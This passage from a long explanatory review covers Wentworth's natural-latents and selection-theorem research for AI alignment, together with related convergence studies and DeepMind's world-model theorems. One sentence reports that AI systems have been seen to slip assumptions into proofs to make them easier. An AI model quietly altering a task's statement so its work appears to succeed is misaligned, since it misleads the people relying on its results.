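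A factor that large is nearly useless in practice. If the stochastic errors total a thousandth of a bit, the theorem allows deterministic errors of almost 1.8 bits, more than the one bit that a yes-or-no latent can hold. Readers using their own AI systems then reduced C to 698, 517, 96, and finally below 7, again with a proof in Lean. The numerical searches had suggested a true value under 2, but one reader found a distribution, built on 30 points around a circle, for which C must exceed 2. That proof relies on exact computer arithmetic rather than Lean. Another reader, mostly using OpenAI's GPT-5.6, extended the theorem to any number of variables, with a factor that depends on that number.

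Some readers wanted a stronger theorem, in which the deterministic latent mediates at least as well as the stochastic one and only the redundancy error may grow. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 showed that this version is false with a counterexample. It uses two fair coins that match nine times in ten, and a stochastic latent that reveals the first coin one time in 100 and is otherwise blank. This latent has a redundancy error of about 0.005 bits and mediates slightly better than a latent that is always blank. A deterministic latent cannot reveal a coin one time in 100. If it is always blank, it mediates slightly too badly to qualify, and if it ever varies, its redundancy error is at least 0.47 bits, about 100 times as much. Making the revelations rarer can make this ratio arbitrarily large. The counterexample does not contradict Lorell's theorem, which adds the errors together, because the blank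 latent's total error is almost the same as the stochastic one's.

Lean guarantees that a proof establishes the statement as written, which may differ from the statement its author intended. One reader had seen AI systems slip in assumptions to make a proof easier. This reader had formalised the conjecture without AI before Lorell's post, and connected the proof to that version too. No serious doubt remains that the conjecture is true. Wentworth and Lorell can now work with deterministic latents, knowing that they give up at most a modest factor.

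Lorell declined to write the argument out in prose, calling it "not suitable for even impolite human company". The proof does not show how to build the deterministic latent, and Lorell still wanted a simpler one that does. Someone searching a neural network for concepts would want that method more than a guarantee that the latent exists. Lorell also expects a proof with a nearly optimal factor to reveal more about the structure of the problem, since a loose bound can come from steps that have little to do with that structure. One of the readers who worked on the extensions doubted that the theorem mattered much to the wider programme, and had mostly enjoyed the challenge.

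### Tiny mixtures

A more damaging limitation has been known since 2024, and no proof has removed it. The translation theorem assumes that Alice and Bob assign exactly the same probabilities to what they observe, which two real minds never do. In *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, Wentworth and Lorell showed how translation can fail when the probabilities are only approximately the same.

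Suppose a cable takes in a million random bits, X₁, and puts out a million bits, X₂. Alice is almost sure that the cable works and the output equals the input, but she allows a 2⁻⁵⁰ chance, about one in a quadrillion, that it is dead and the output is random. Bob is almost sure that it is dead and allows the same chance that it works. The KL divergence between their beliefs is about 50 bits in either direction, which is small compared with the million bits in each observation.

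For Alice, the million-bit message is a natural latent. It mediates perfectly, and she can recover it from either end of the cable unless the cable is dead. That possibility adds an error of 1,000,000 × 2⁻⁵⁰ bits, less than a billionth of a bit. For Bob, the two ends are almost independent, so an empty latent is natural to the same precision.

Larger numbers make the mismatch worse. With a message of N bits and a chance of 2⁻ᵏ, the divergence is about k bits and each latent's error is about N × 2⁻ᵏ. If k is twice log₂ N, the errors shrink towards zero as N grows. The latents, however, differ by N bits, which is exponentially more than k.

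One commenter thought this was how learning should work rather than a defect, since a short paper reporting a decisive experiment can change which concepts a whole field uses. Another doubted that a sensible agent would form a single latent here. The agent would instead keep two hypotheses, "the cable works" and "the cable is dead", each with its own latent, and Alice and Bob agree completely on those. This second answer seems the most promising, but it needs a theory of how an agent divides its beliefs into hypotheses, which natural latents do not provide.

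Wentworth and Lorell considered measuring closeness differently, or tying both agents to one true distribution. They also tried resampled latents, which still differ by about a million bits in the cable example, although the agents nearly agree on what each value of a latent implies about the cable. They then proved a general bound of this kind, but called it mediocre because it worsens as the number of variables grows. The repair also fits poorly with the rest of the theory, because resampling produces stochastic latents, which they had hoped to stop using.

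### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) also addresses when two minds must use the same latents, but it starts from how a mind stores information for later use. Abram Demski's review *Condensation* (2025) explains the theory with the example of an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions from a known list, and the clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of those questions. The only quantity to minimize is the total amount of text fetched.

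Demski's *Condensation and Relevance* (2026) describes condensation as sorting information into discrete droplets, so that a typical question needs only a few of them. Ordinary compression, by contrast, minimizes only the total length of the text, even if the result is hard to separate by topic. Suppose fluid mechanics and population dynamics each need 10 pages of their own and the same 30 pages on differential equations. If each subject has its own 40-page notebook, a reader who asks about both needs 80 pages. If a single notebook combines them, a reader who asks about only one still gets all 50 pages. If the differential equations go in a shared third notebook, a reader needs 40 pages for either subject and 50 for both, and no arrangement can do better.

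In the mathematical version, the questions are random variables, the notebooks are latents, and entropy replaces the page count. The amount of reading needed to answer a set of questions can never be lower than the joint entropy of their answers. A condensation is perfect if it reaches that minimum for every set of questions. Eisenstat proved that any two nearly perfect condensations of the same variables approximately correspond.

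Any natural latent yields a condensation with at most twice its error, and the theorem that two natural latents determine each other is a special case of Eisenstat's theorem. His theorem covers a hierarchy of concepts, such as a cluster within a group of clusters, whereas a natural latent is a single undivided variable. But a perfect condensation requires each answer, on its own, to determine every latent tagged with it, which reintroduces the demanding redundancy condition.

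In *Research directions in condensation* (2026), Eisenstat relaxes the earlier requirement, asking only that a sufficiently large share of the relevant observations determine a latent. In his example, each observation is the sum of two rolls from different biased dice. One sum reveals little about either die, but many sums together reveal both biases. He calls for less artificial examples, but these are hard to find because the strongest uniqueness result needs latents at clearly separate scales. In a picture of a tree, for instance, the tree's position and the shape of a large branch are too close in scale. Without that separation, each latent in one scheme corresponds only to some small group of latents in the other.

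Demski adds that condensation does not account for how much computation is required, and that even approximately perfect condensations do not always exist. Eisenstat thinks Wentworth's theory assumes too strongly that there is a single correct way to describe the world, though Demski points out that the current mathematics of condensation also picks out one correct set of latents.

### What was missing at the end of 2025

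The conjecture was still open at the end of 2025, but Wentworth did not include it in his list of likely next obstacles. He was more concerned with the form that concepts take. Engineers and scientists draw circuits, dependency graphs and many other things as boxes joined by lines, and he wanted to know whether all high-level descriptions can take this form, and why. A commenter suspected that we see such diagrams only where our minds can follow them. Nobody draws a diagram of why methanol freezes at −98 °C and not at −96 °C, because it would need too many tangled arrows to follow.

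Wentworth also had no efficient way to generate realistic details from a summary. For example, generating a small patch of gas molecules from the gas's temperature requires a realistic boundary for the patch, and producing that boundary is itself an unsolved problem.

He understood even less about how a network learns to represent the patterns in its training data. He expected to need singular learning theory, which relates what a network learns to the geometry of its loss across all possible weights. A commenter objected that the basic theory describes a learner that evaluates every setting of the weights, while real training uses only information near the current setting. If a solution has 1,000 parts that are useless until all are in place, a learner that evaluates every setting can find it, but training by small steps almost certainly never will.

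## Do people and AI systems in fact share concepts?

The translation theorem leaves open whether minds that learn from data end up with the same concepts. In 2021, Wentworth planned to build tools to find out, but most measurements since then have come from universities.

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that neural networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The four authors, all at MIT, do not cite Wentworth, and connect the idea to Plato, to philosophers who hold that science converges on the truth, and to a decade of research on whether networks learn the same features. An online survey of AI safety research nevertheless lists the paper as an output of Wentworth's agenda, in its entry on *Natural Abstractions*. The main studies that followed in 2025 and 2026 took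 their question from Huh and colleagues.

### Comparing neighbours

A network turns each input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Each network has its own coordinates, so researchers compare two networks by checking whether they place the same inputs close together, not by matching their embeddings number by number. Huh and colleagues did this with a score called mutual nearest neighbours. For each picture in a collection, they listed the ten others with the closest embeddings in each network, then calculated what fraction of the ten were on both lists. A score of 1 means that the lists always match. Unrelated networks would score about 0.01 on a collection of 1,024 pictures.

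Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs of places. Models that did well on a wide range of other image tasks agreed with each other more than weak models did. They then compared vision models given only images from Wikipedia with language models given only the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models. Even so, the score reached only 0.16, meaning that fewer than two neighbours in ten matched. They left open whether the gap reflected noise or major differences.

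They offer three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations are good for many tasks than for one, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and training favours simple solutions. They also give a mathematical argument for an idealised world in which every event produces one picture and one caption, and either is enough to identify the event. One family of training methods makes the similarity of two embeddings match, up to a constant, the pointwise mutual information

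log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))],

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together. If each occurs 10 per cent of the time and they occur together 5 per cent of the time, the ratio inside the logarithm is 5. In the idealised world this ratio is the same for pictures and captions, so both networks learn the same similarities.

In this world, the event is also an exact natural latent over the picture and the caption, because each determines the event and they have nothing else in common. Real captions leave out most of what is in a picture, and Huh and colleagues admit that no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech".

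### How much of the similarity is real?

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identified two ways in which large networks can look similar by accident. The first affects measures such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities between all pairs of inputs, not only neighbours. If embeddings are long and the collection of inputs is small, CKA gives a positive score even to unrelated networks. The second arises when researchers compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. A high score by chance becomes more likely as the number of comparisons grows, from 288 for networks with 12 and 24 layers to 1,152 for networks with twice as many layers.

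To correct the scores, they repeatedly shuffle the data so that images no longer go with their own captions, and recalculate the best match each time. The new zero point is a score that shuffled data exceed at most 5 per cent of the time. If that threshold is 0.30, for example, a raw score of 0.40 becomes (0.40 − 0.30)/(1 − 0.30), or about 0.14.

Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It reduced the correlation between CKA scores and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. (The correlation measures how steadily a score rises with capability, not how high it gets.) As capability rose, the networks increasingly agreed on which inputs were neighbours, but not on how far apart they were. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that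 networks converge on local neighbourhoods rather than one overall geometry.

The neighbour score also has a problem. In a collection of 1,024 images, a picture's nearest neighbours may have little to do with it, because the collection contains nothing closer. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with up to 15 million images and captions. With the larger collection, a vision model can match a picture of a car to another car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same model of car, so the two choices differ even though both are sensible.

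As the collection grew, the score for the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 to 0.008 with ten neighbours, and from 0.058 to 0.001 with only the nearest one. Agreement between two vision models or two language models persisted. Agreement between vision and language models also persisted when the list of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection, to 1 per cent of its size. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but organise the details within them differently. They also found that the newest language models do not continue the upward trend.

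This probably also explains the agreement that survived the earlier correction. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are about 1 per cent of the collection, so the "local" test was a test of broad categories. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) ranks measures of agreement from weaker to stronger and reaches a compatible conclusion. The Platonic hypothesis is about agreement in the strongest sense, but the evidence for it comes from neighbour overlap, one of the weaker measures.

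### Translating without a dictionary

*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a more impressive result, from models that all process text. Its system, vec2vec, translates one model's embeddings into another's without needing any text embedded by both. The researchers trained it on two separate sets of a million short passages each, drawn from the same collection of questions and Wikipedia-based answers.

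The system maps both kinds of embedding into a shared space and back out again. Training rewards it when three things happen:

- Translated embeddings are hard to tell apart from the target model's real ones.
- An embedding translated there and back ends up close to where it started.
- Translation preserves the similarities between pairs of embeddings.

Jha and colleagues tested translation between five models, covering all 20 pairings of source and target. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The average similarity between a translation and the correct embedding ranged from 0.74 to 0.92. The correct embedding was the closest of 8,192 candidates to the translation between 82 and 100 per cent of the time.

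Six of the 20 directions were easy because they connect three models built on the same earlier network, BERT. For these, untranslated embeddings already identified the right text at least 99 per cent of the time. In the other 14, untranslated embeddings almost never identified the right text, so vec2vec had found a real correspondence. It was less reliable on unfamiliar material such as medical records, where accuracy ranged from 1 per cent to 100 per cent, depending on the pair of models. Training was also unstable, so the researchers ran it several times and kept the best attempt.

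This translation is much closer to what Wentworth wants than a neighbour score is, because someone who knows one model can use it to learn about texts that only the other has processed. But Jha and colleagues limit their hypothesis to networks with the same training objective and the same kind of data, and a person and an AI differ in both.

### Similar embeddings and shared concepts

All these networks learned from photographs that people took or text that people wrote. Satellite images and medical scans would make the data more varied, but people also designed the instruments that produce them and chose where to point them. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often try to imitate human reasoning, and that the available hardware favours certain designs. Convergence among these networks might therefore reflect a shared human source as much as the structure of the world.

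Some evidence comes from animals. *Natural Abstractions*, the review by Chan, Lang and Jenner, notes that fruit flies, pigeons, turtles and macaques all have neurons that respond to edges at particular angles. But the arrangement of these neurons differs between species. The review found mixed evidence in artificial networks too. In one experiment, networks with the same design, trained on the same data in the same order, still learned different representations for a task in abstract algebra.

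Direct comparisons with people are rarer. Huh and colleagues reproduced an earlier finding that language models trained only on text arrange colours much as human vision does. Researchers have also found human chess concepts in AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system. These cases are encouraging, but colour and chess are unusually well defined.

Two networks can have a perfect similarity score without sharing a concept in Wentworth's sense. Suppose one network represents a gear by its speed s and temperature t, and another by (s + t)/√2 and (s − t)/√2. Every distance between gears is the same in both, so they have identical neighbours and the highest possible CKA score. But only the first network uses the natural abstractions, so these measures cannot test whether networks share those abstractions, which is part of the hypothesis.

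A low score would not refute the hypothesis either, because two networks could both track temperature exactly and use their remaining coordinates for different things. Wentworth predicts shared summaries rather than identical minds, so networks that agree broadly about cars but disagree about which cars are most alike may be roughly what he should expect. The studies of neighbours and translation did not test the hypothesis directly. A direct test would pick two parts of the input, look for a candidate latent in each network, and measure whether it meets the two conditions for a natural latent.

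Philosophers would add that correlation does not settle what a representation is about. If part of a network responds both to horses and to cows seen in the dark, correlation alone does not show whether it represents "horse" or "horse or dimly lit cow", which philosophers call the disjunction problem. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similarity measures based on covariance cannot solve this problem, and suggests studying how a system uses its representations in tasks. That approach would also suit alignment better, because an AI's concept of a person matters mostly for what the AI does with it.

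### The reviews of 2023

Chan, Lang and Jenner published their review before most of these experiments. They split Wentworth's theory into two hypotheses: that many minds learn similar abstractions, and that redundant information describes those abstractions mathematically. They then split it further into nine smaller claims. They also wrote full proofs of two theorems that Wentworth had only sketched, but concluded that the theorems gave little support to the main claims. No theorem showed that different minds learn the same abstractions, that abstractions are discrete, or that their summaries are small. Wentworth had described the claim about small summaries as "basically proven", and admitted in reply that he had been overexcited.

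One of the reviewers' objections concerns how to divide the world into parts. Suppose two particles are always on the same side of a room, either both left or both right. Each particle's position reveals which side the other is on, so that information is redundant. But a physicist could also describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, and then the redundancy can vanish. Wentworth replied that physical influence is local, which is a strong reason to divide the world into local patches. The reviewers were not convinced, because it also seems reasonable to describe many particles by their centre of mass and their distances from it. The later translation theorem does not settle this, since it assumes that both agents already agree on the parts.

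They also raised the problem that a mind can hold information in a form nobody else can use, as Bob's list of molecules illustrates. For example, a message scrambled with a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse still contains all the original information. Wentworth agreed that the theory needed an account of how minds encode abstractions, and said developing one had become his main project.

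The reviewers had equally serious doubts about method. In April, September and December 2021, Wentworth expected to run experiments soon, but by March 2023 he had run no major test, only fairly simple checks on networks that read handwritten digits. The reviewers thought ordinary interpretability research was already making progress on the question without his theory. Wentworth answered that it worked mainly for small, simple circuits such as edge detectors, and that a premature experiment could easily measure the wrong thing. He also preferred to leave proofs rough until he knew which definitions were right. His reasons are a fair defence of exploratory work, but his approach left others unable to tell how much of the theory they could rely on.

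Nate Soares of MIRI, who had once pursued the same idea, was harsher about the mathematics in his review that year. He agreed that even a superintelligence would need the concept of a gas's energy, and hoped that something similar might be true of trees and windows. But Wentworth's theorem about redundant information worked only for an infinite number of variables, whereas the number of trees or windows in the world is finite. Soares had tried to derive a finite version, without success.

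He also examined a theorem that Wentworth hoped would explain why the world allows simple summaries. Roughly, the theorem is that if a small summary captures all the information in the data about some hidden quantities, then the data follow a particular family of convenient distributions. Soares objected that the theorem assumes a small summary exists, which is what it was supposed to explain. Wentworth agreed that this was a large gap he had overlooked.

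The complaint about infinity does not apply to the later theory of natural latents, whose error bounds hold for as few as two parts. The theory does not yet explain why small summaries are so common. Soares's broader worry is that a definition loose enough to include windows will include many other abstractions, and that a mind's design, training and goals will determine which of them it uses. The theory has not resolved this worry, which gets some support from the finding that vision and language models divide up the same category differently.

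### Love, humour and other human concepts

Alignment depends more on concepts such as harm, consent and love than on concepts such as windows, so the doubt about love and humour in a comment on John Wentworth's 2025 update is serious. A person can understand a friend's grief partly by imagining it, but an AI with a different design might not be able to do this.

A good reply to the simplest form of this objection is that a concept can depend on human minds and still be learnable from outside. People are part of the world an AI has to predict, and it would be hard to predict novels, letters and court cases without some summary of what love makes people do. Chan, Lang and Jenner likewise think that cars are probably natural abstractions, even though cars exist only because people make them.

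The commenter's further point is harder to answer. Human values change as people learn and reflect, in ways that depend on how human minds work. An AI might use the word "love" correctly in every case people have met so far and still extend it to new cases in ways nobody would accept. Engineers could instead aim the AI at what people would want after long reflection, but the commenter doubted that an AI would form such a complicated concept unless someone taught it. Another commenter added that an AI could have a concept without engineers being able to point to it. A humanlike design would help the AI form the concept but wouldn't help engineers point to it.

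The experiments on convergence provide almost no evidence about whether AI systems share human concepts of values. They use photographs and captions, which mostly cover visible things, and a model can pick the right text out of thousands without understanding the values in it as a person would. If AI systems agree with us about values only as much as vision and language models agree about pictures, they will share our broad categories but differ on the details. Those differences hardly matter for a concept like cars, but they matter for consent, because two people who both value consent can still disagree badly about whether someone has given it.

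## What do selection theorems say about the inside of successful agents?

Engineers who want to redirect an AI's goal need to know what form a goal takes inside a machine, and they can't learn this from shared concepts alone. In his second framework, Wentworth tries to infer it from the fact that the machine performs well.

For example, suppose traders bet repeatedly, at even odds, on a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Staking everything on each toss gives the highest average winnings, but a single loss wipes the trader out, and only about one such trader in 27,000 still has money after 20 tosses. A trader who stakes 20 per cent each time will typically have about 7.5 times the original sum after 100 tosses, and no other fixed fraction does better in the long run. After years of betting, the richest traders will probably be those who stake about 20 per cent, whether they calculated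 the figure or chose it by luck. This result is the Kelly criterion, which Wentworth's *Selection Theorems* (2021) lists among the selection theorems that already existed.

Evolution, markets and machine learning all keep what performs well and discard the rest. Wentworth proposed to prove what goals, world models and internal parts the survivors must have. He suggested trying to turn patterns in nature into general theorems. For example, animals that stay in one place usually don't develop brains. He expected the results to merge eventually into a few "Fundamental Theorems of Agency".

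Wentworth described the target as the "type signature" of an agent. Programmers use this term for the kind of input a function takes and the kind of output it gives, so "add 1" and "multiply by 2" have the same type signature. For an agent, he wants to know what its main parts are, what passes between them and the environment, and how they correspond to the underlying cells or weights. *Understanding Selection Theorems* (2022), a short introduction to the programme, gives the example of a robot that prefers polished floors until it has polished one, and then prefers them bare, so it applies and removes polish forever. The flaw is in the type signature of its goal, which takes the current state of the floor as an input. An owner who keeps only the prototypes that finish the job will end up with robots whose goals have a different type signature.

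### How cyclic preferences lose money

Coherence theorems are the best-known example. Suppose an agent prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry and a cherry to an apple, and will pay $1 to swap what it has for something it prefers. It starts with a cherry, pays $1 for a banana, pays $1 for an apple, and pays another $1 to get the cherry back. It now holds what it started with and is $3 poorer than if it had refused every swap.

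Inconsistent beliefs are costly too. An agent might pay 60 cents each for two tickets, one worth $1 if it rains and the other worth $1 if it stays dry. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the agent loses 20 cents whatever the weather.

One strategy dominates another if it never does worse and sometimes does better. A coherence theorem shows that every undominated strategy is equivalent to maximising expected utility. An agent with such a strategy behaves as if it assigned a number to each outcome, weighted the numbers by consistent probabilities, and chose the action with the highest average. If selection removes dominated strategies, the remaining agents will behave this way.

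The theorem needs strong assumptions. The agent's choices must all be bets on outcomes that the theorist has listed in advance. Its preferences must stay fixed, must cover every pair of outcomes, and must not depend on how it reached its present position. Its losses must also be measurable in some resource, such as money. *Understanding Selection Theorems* objects that a good theorem would derive the resource instead of assuming it. Reproductive fitness, for example, is a useful summary for biologists, but an organism cannot spend it.

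A commenter on Wentworth's post objected similarly that coherence arguments imply little unless the agent wants some resource only for what it can buy. If the agent with the fruit enjoys swapping, spending $3 on swaps is not a mistake. A theorist with enough freedom to say what an agent values can describe any behaviour as maximising something. Wentworth agreed that the existing theorems have serious problems in their hidden assumptions, and said that this was why they fail for humans. His programme was meant to find better theorems.

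### One agent or several?

Wentworth found one of these problems when he tried to apply coherence theorems to financial markets. A market is hard to exploit, yet it doesn't behave as if it had a single utility function, because its next move depends on its internal state, namely who currently owns what.

A household choosing a flat has the same structure. One partner cares about space and the other about a short commute, and they move only if the move makes neither of them worse off. They rate three flats out of ten:

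| Flat | Space | Commute |
|---|---|---|
| Large, in the suburbs | 8 | 3 |
| The same, but damp and further out | 7 | 2 |
| Small, in the centre | 3 | 8 |

The household will leave the damp flat for the better large one. It will never swap the better large flat for the small one, or the small one for the better large one. If it had a single utility function, those two refusals would mean that it valued these two flats equally. It would then also prefer the small flat to the damp one and accept that swap. But it refuses, because the partner who wants space would drop from 7 to 3.

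Nobody can lead this household in a circle, as with the fruit, because no move ever makes either partner worse off. Wentworth's "subagents" argument generalises this: in the setting of a coherence theorem, an agent with internal state can act like a committee whose members have different utility functions, choosing options where no change would help one member without harming another. People have internal state, and so do many AI systems trained by reinforcement learning. If the argument is right, such a system may have no single utility function for an engineer to find. The argument leaves open what world model the system has and how its parts are arranged.

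### Must a good regulator contain a model?

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem with the slogan that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Their regulator observes the system's state and responds, and the state and response together produce an outcome. A regulator is good if it makes the entropy of the outcome as low as possible, as a heating system does when it keeps a room at one temperature.

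They proved something much weaker than the slogan. A best regulator never needs to choose at random and can always give the same response to the same state. This is because entropy is a concave function of the probabilities. If the regulator mixes two responses, the graph of entropy against the mixing probability bulges upwards, so its lowest point is at one end, where the regulator always chooses the same response. A regulator that does nothing in every state also meets this condition. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind remark in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) that it takes some imagination to get the usual lesson from the theorem.

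Wentworth repaired the theorem in February 2021, seven months before he announced the programme. His regulator receives evidence, stores information from it in a memory, and only then receives its task. It must act on the memory and the task alone. If the range of possible tasks is wide enough, the memory must determine the probability of every hidden state given the evidence, and the smallest adequate memory contains nothing else.

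To see why, suppose a forecaster looks at the sky and leaves a note for an assistant, who sees only the note and is then offered a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. One kind of sky means a 30 per cent chance of rain and another means 60 per cent. If the forecaster writes the same note for both, the assistant will make the wrong choice in one case when the ticket costs 45 cents. There is a price between any two different probabilities, so a note that leads to the right choice at every price must record the probability exactly.

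The repair works because the regulator must prepare for many tasks, and later theorems use the same idea. The internal model principle in control engineering is a similar result. It roughly requires a feedback regulator to contain a model of its environment, though one researcher who wrote an explanation of it cautioned that every word of that statement needs qualification.

### The giant lookup table

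Even the repaired theorem concerns only the information in a regulator's memory. A system might hold that information without having the structure of an agent, which consists of a goal, a model of the world, and a procedure that searches the model for a plan. In 2022 Wentworth asked whether a system that behaves like an agent must also have this structure, and he named this question the agent-like structure problem.

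The standard counterexample is a giant lookup table. It lists every sequence of observations a system could receive and the action a skilled agent would take after each one. A machine that only reads from this table behaves exactly like the agent, but it has no separate goal and does no planning.

Such tables are enormous. If a robot can distinguish ten situations at each step and its action depends on the last 20 steps, the table needs 10²⁰ rows. Dovetail, a research group led by Alex Altair, wants to use their size to exclude them. *Our Writings*, the group's list of publications, explains that a program storing a large enough table is longer than one that computes the answers. A theorem could therefore consider only systems that perform well and have short programs. This restriction seems reasonable, since brains and neural networks have limited room.

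But a compact collection of rules of thumb can also perform well, so excluding tables doesn't prove that only agents are left. Commenters raised this objection to retargeting an AI's search. Dovetail would need to show that, over a wide enough range of environments, such collections also become too long or start to fail.

### Two theorems from Google DeepMind

Richens and Everitt concluded that an agent that can cope with changes in its environment must have a causal model, which records what influences what and so predicts the effects of an intervention. For example, someone with a causal model knows that a falling barometer predicts a storm, but that pushing the needle down won't cause one.

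The theorem covers an agent that makes one decision, which can't affect the events that determine whether it was a good one. For example, a doctor's diagnosis doesn't change which disease the patient has. The theorem also assumes that the best decision depends on how the environment works. A local change resets or alters individual variables without reference to the others, and the agent must do well after any such change or random mixture of them. It knows which change has occurred but can't practise under the new conditions.

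Their method recovers the model from the point at which the agent switches decisions. Suppose an agent earns a reward for guessing correctly whether a machine is broken. The machine breaks by itself with an unknown probability p, and a saboteur also breaks it with a known probability q. The agent should guess "broken" once q + (1 − q)p exceeds one half. If it switches when q reaches 0.375, then p must be 0.2. Researchers can repeat the test while changing other variables to find which ones affect the machine.

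Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all decision problems of this kind, perfect decisions under all such changes determine the causal model of everything that affects the reward. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to the shortfall, and the model may omit weak causal links. They also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to make good decisions. The result's weakness is that it assumes competence after every local change, which no real system has.

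Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, varied the agent's goals instead of its environment. The environment has fixed rules and finitely many states, all visible to the agent. The agent can get from any state to any other, and it never acts at random. It receives a goal with several steps, such as "reach the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher".

The proof again gives the agent a choice. Suppose a lever opens a door 30 per cent of the time. If the agent presses the left button, it succeeds if the door opens at most k times in 100 pulls. If it presses the right button, it succeeds if the door opens more than k times. A perfect agent chooses right when k is below 30 and left when k is 30 or more. An observer who sees only which button the agent presses at each k can infer that the lever works about 30 per cent of the time.

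In general, let P be the true probability that an action in one state leads to another, and P̂ the estimate recovered from the agent's choices. For goals of up to n steps, the theorem guarantees that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

Here δ is the agent's failure rate relative to the best possible agent, so an agent with δ = 0.1 succeeds at least 90 per cent as often. For that agent, with goals of up to 101 steps and P = 0.3, the error is at most 0.07. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best, but on goals of up to 10,001 steps, must encode the same probability to within about 0.02.

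The guarantee is much less useful for rare events. If an action causes an accident one time in 1,000, the first of these agents could be wrong by 0.0047, nearly five times the true probability. An agent could therefore be generally competent without having learned about a rare disaster. Richens and colleagues also prove that nothing can be recovered from agents that are competent only at goals they can reach in one step.

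They tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their trained agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. The recovered model was still accurate on average, and it improved as the agents mastered longer goals. This is encouraging, but the environment is tiny compared with anything a language model deals with.

The theorem also applies to lookup tables. A large enough table of good responses would pass every test, and an observer could extract a world model from it. The table's behaviour encodes that model in the same sense that Bob's list of molecules encodes the temperature. Richens and colleagues accept that they prove only that the agent's behaviour encodes a model, not that the agent uses one to plan.

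### Separate origins, then a shared literature

Both DeepMind papers cite Wentworth, but only for his criticism of the good regulator theorem. They present their results as contributions to research on causality and reinforcement learning, so the theorems probably arose separately from his programme. LessWrong users soon adopted them, and the forum's index of posts on selection theorems includes two explanations of the 2024 paper, both from December 2024.

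By 2026 the two lines of work had met. Dovetail, funded by ARIA, the British agency that also funded work on natural latents, set out to remove assumptions from the 2025 theorem. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that randomize their actions and can't see the whole state of their environment. For agents that randomize, the bound requires a failure rate below one half, because an agent can choose between the two buttons by tossing a coin without knowing how often the lever works. It wins half the time, which is at least half as often as the best agent.

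In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) considered an agent with only one goal. They proved that if every possible environment with n states and m actions is equally likely, learning the best policy gives exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the environment. There are mⁿ policies that assign one action to each state, and swapping the labels of actions shows that each is best in an equal share of environments. In DeepMind's test environment this comes to about 46 bits, while a full description would need 1,900 separate probabilities. An agent can therefore pursue one goal perfectly with much less information than a full description contains. The result covers only perfect agents without memory, and they make no claim about what form the information takes.

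Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University took the term "selection theorem" directly from Wentworth. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves that an agent needs a memory even if it only has to do well on average over a set of tests. Suppose two histories lead to the same view of a closed door, but the door will open with probability 0.8 after one and 0.2 after the other. An agent whose memory is the same after both histories must bet the same way in both cases, so it wins half its bets on average when it could have won 80 per cent. If an agent wins more than half its bets on average, its memory must differ between the two histories.

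Nayebi also proves that two agents with near-perfect results on the same tests have equivalent memories, provided that neither stores any distinction the tests don't require. This is close to the convergence Wentworth hopes for, but it depends heavily on that condition, and real networks store plenty of things they don't need. A further result, which Nayebi describes as informational modularity, shows that memory must keep the distinctions needed for each group of tasks. It doesn't show that memory must have separate parts, since one tangled memory could keep all the distinctions. Nayebi stresses that no theorem can show that an agent must make distinctions its tasks never test.

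*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a paper by AI developers, cites the 2025 theorem as a reason to train language models that simulate the environments in which AI agents work. The theorem only partly supports this, because it implies that a sufficiently general agent already has a world model. Richens and colleagues argue more carefully that if developers can't avoid the difficulty of learning a world model, they may as well tackle it directly.

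### Is "agent" the right starting point?

One reviewer of Wentworth's post called selection theorems the most promising approach to the foundations of agency and compared them to a result about sorting. Any program that sorts ten items by comparing them in pairs, on any computer, needs at least 22 comparisons in the worst case, because there are 3,628,800 possible orders and each comparison can at best halve the number remaining. The reviewer hoped for equally general guarantees about the safety of AI systems.

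The same reviewer doubted that selection theorems should be about agents. A language model trained only to predict text is a powerful product of selection, but it doesn't obviously have goals. The reviewer wanted theorems about whatever an optimisation process produces, whether or not it is an agent. Such theorems would cover more systems, but less can be proved from fewer assumptions.

Another reader valued the post but had seen little research follow it in the next couple of years, and wondered whether the problem was too hard for the field at that stage. LessWrong's index supports this observation, since most of the 20 posts it lists up to early 2026 explain earlier results, ask questions or propose work. The theorems of 2024 to 2026 partly address this complaint, although the first two came from a company laboratory.

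A commenter also asked how selection theorems would help with alignment if AI systems were not safe by default. Wentworth answered that the theorems could establish what kind of thing human values are, so that an AI could learn them under realistic assumptions, and could show researchers what to look for when they search a trained network for an agent with its own goals. Both uses need theorems about goals, but the DeepMind theorems and their successors take the goal or reward as given and derive what the agent must know about the world.

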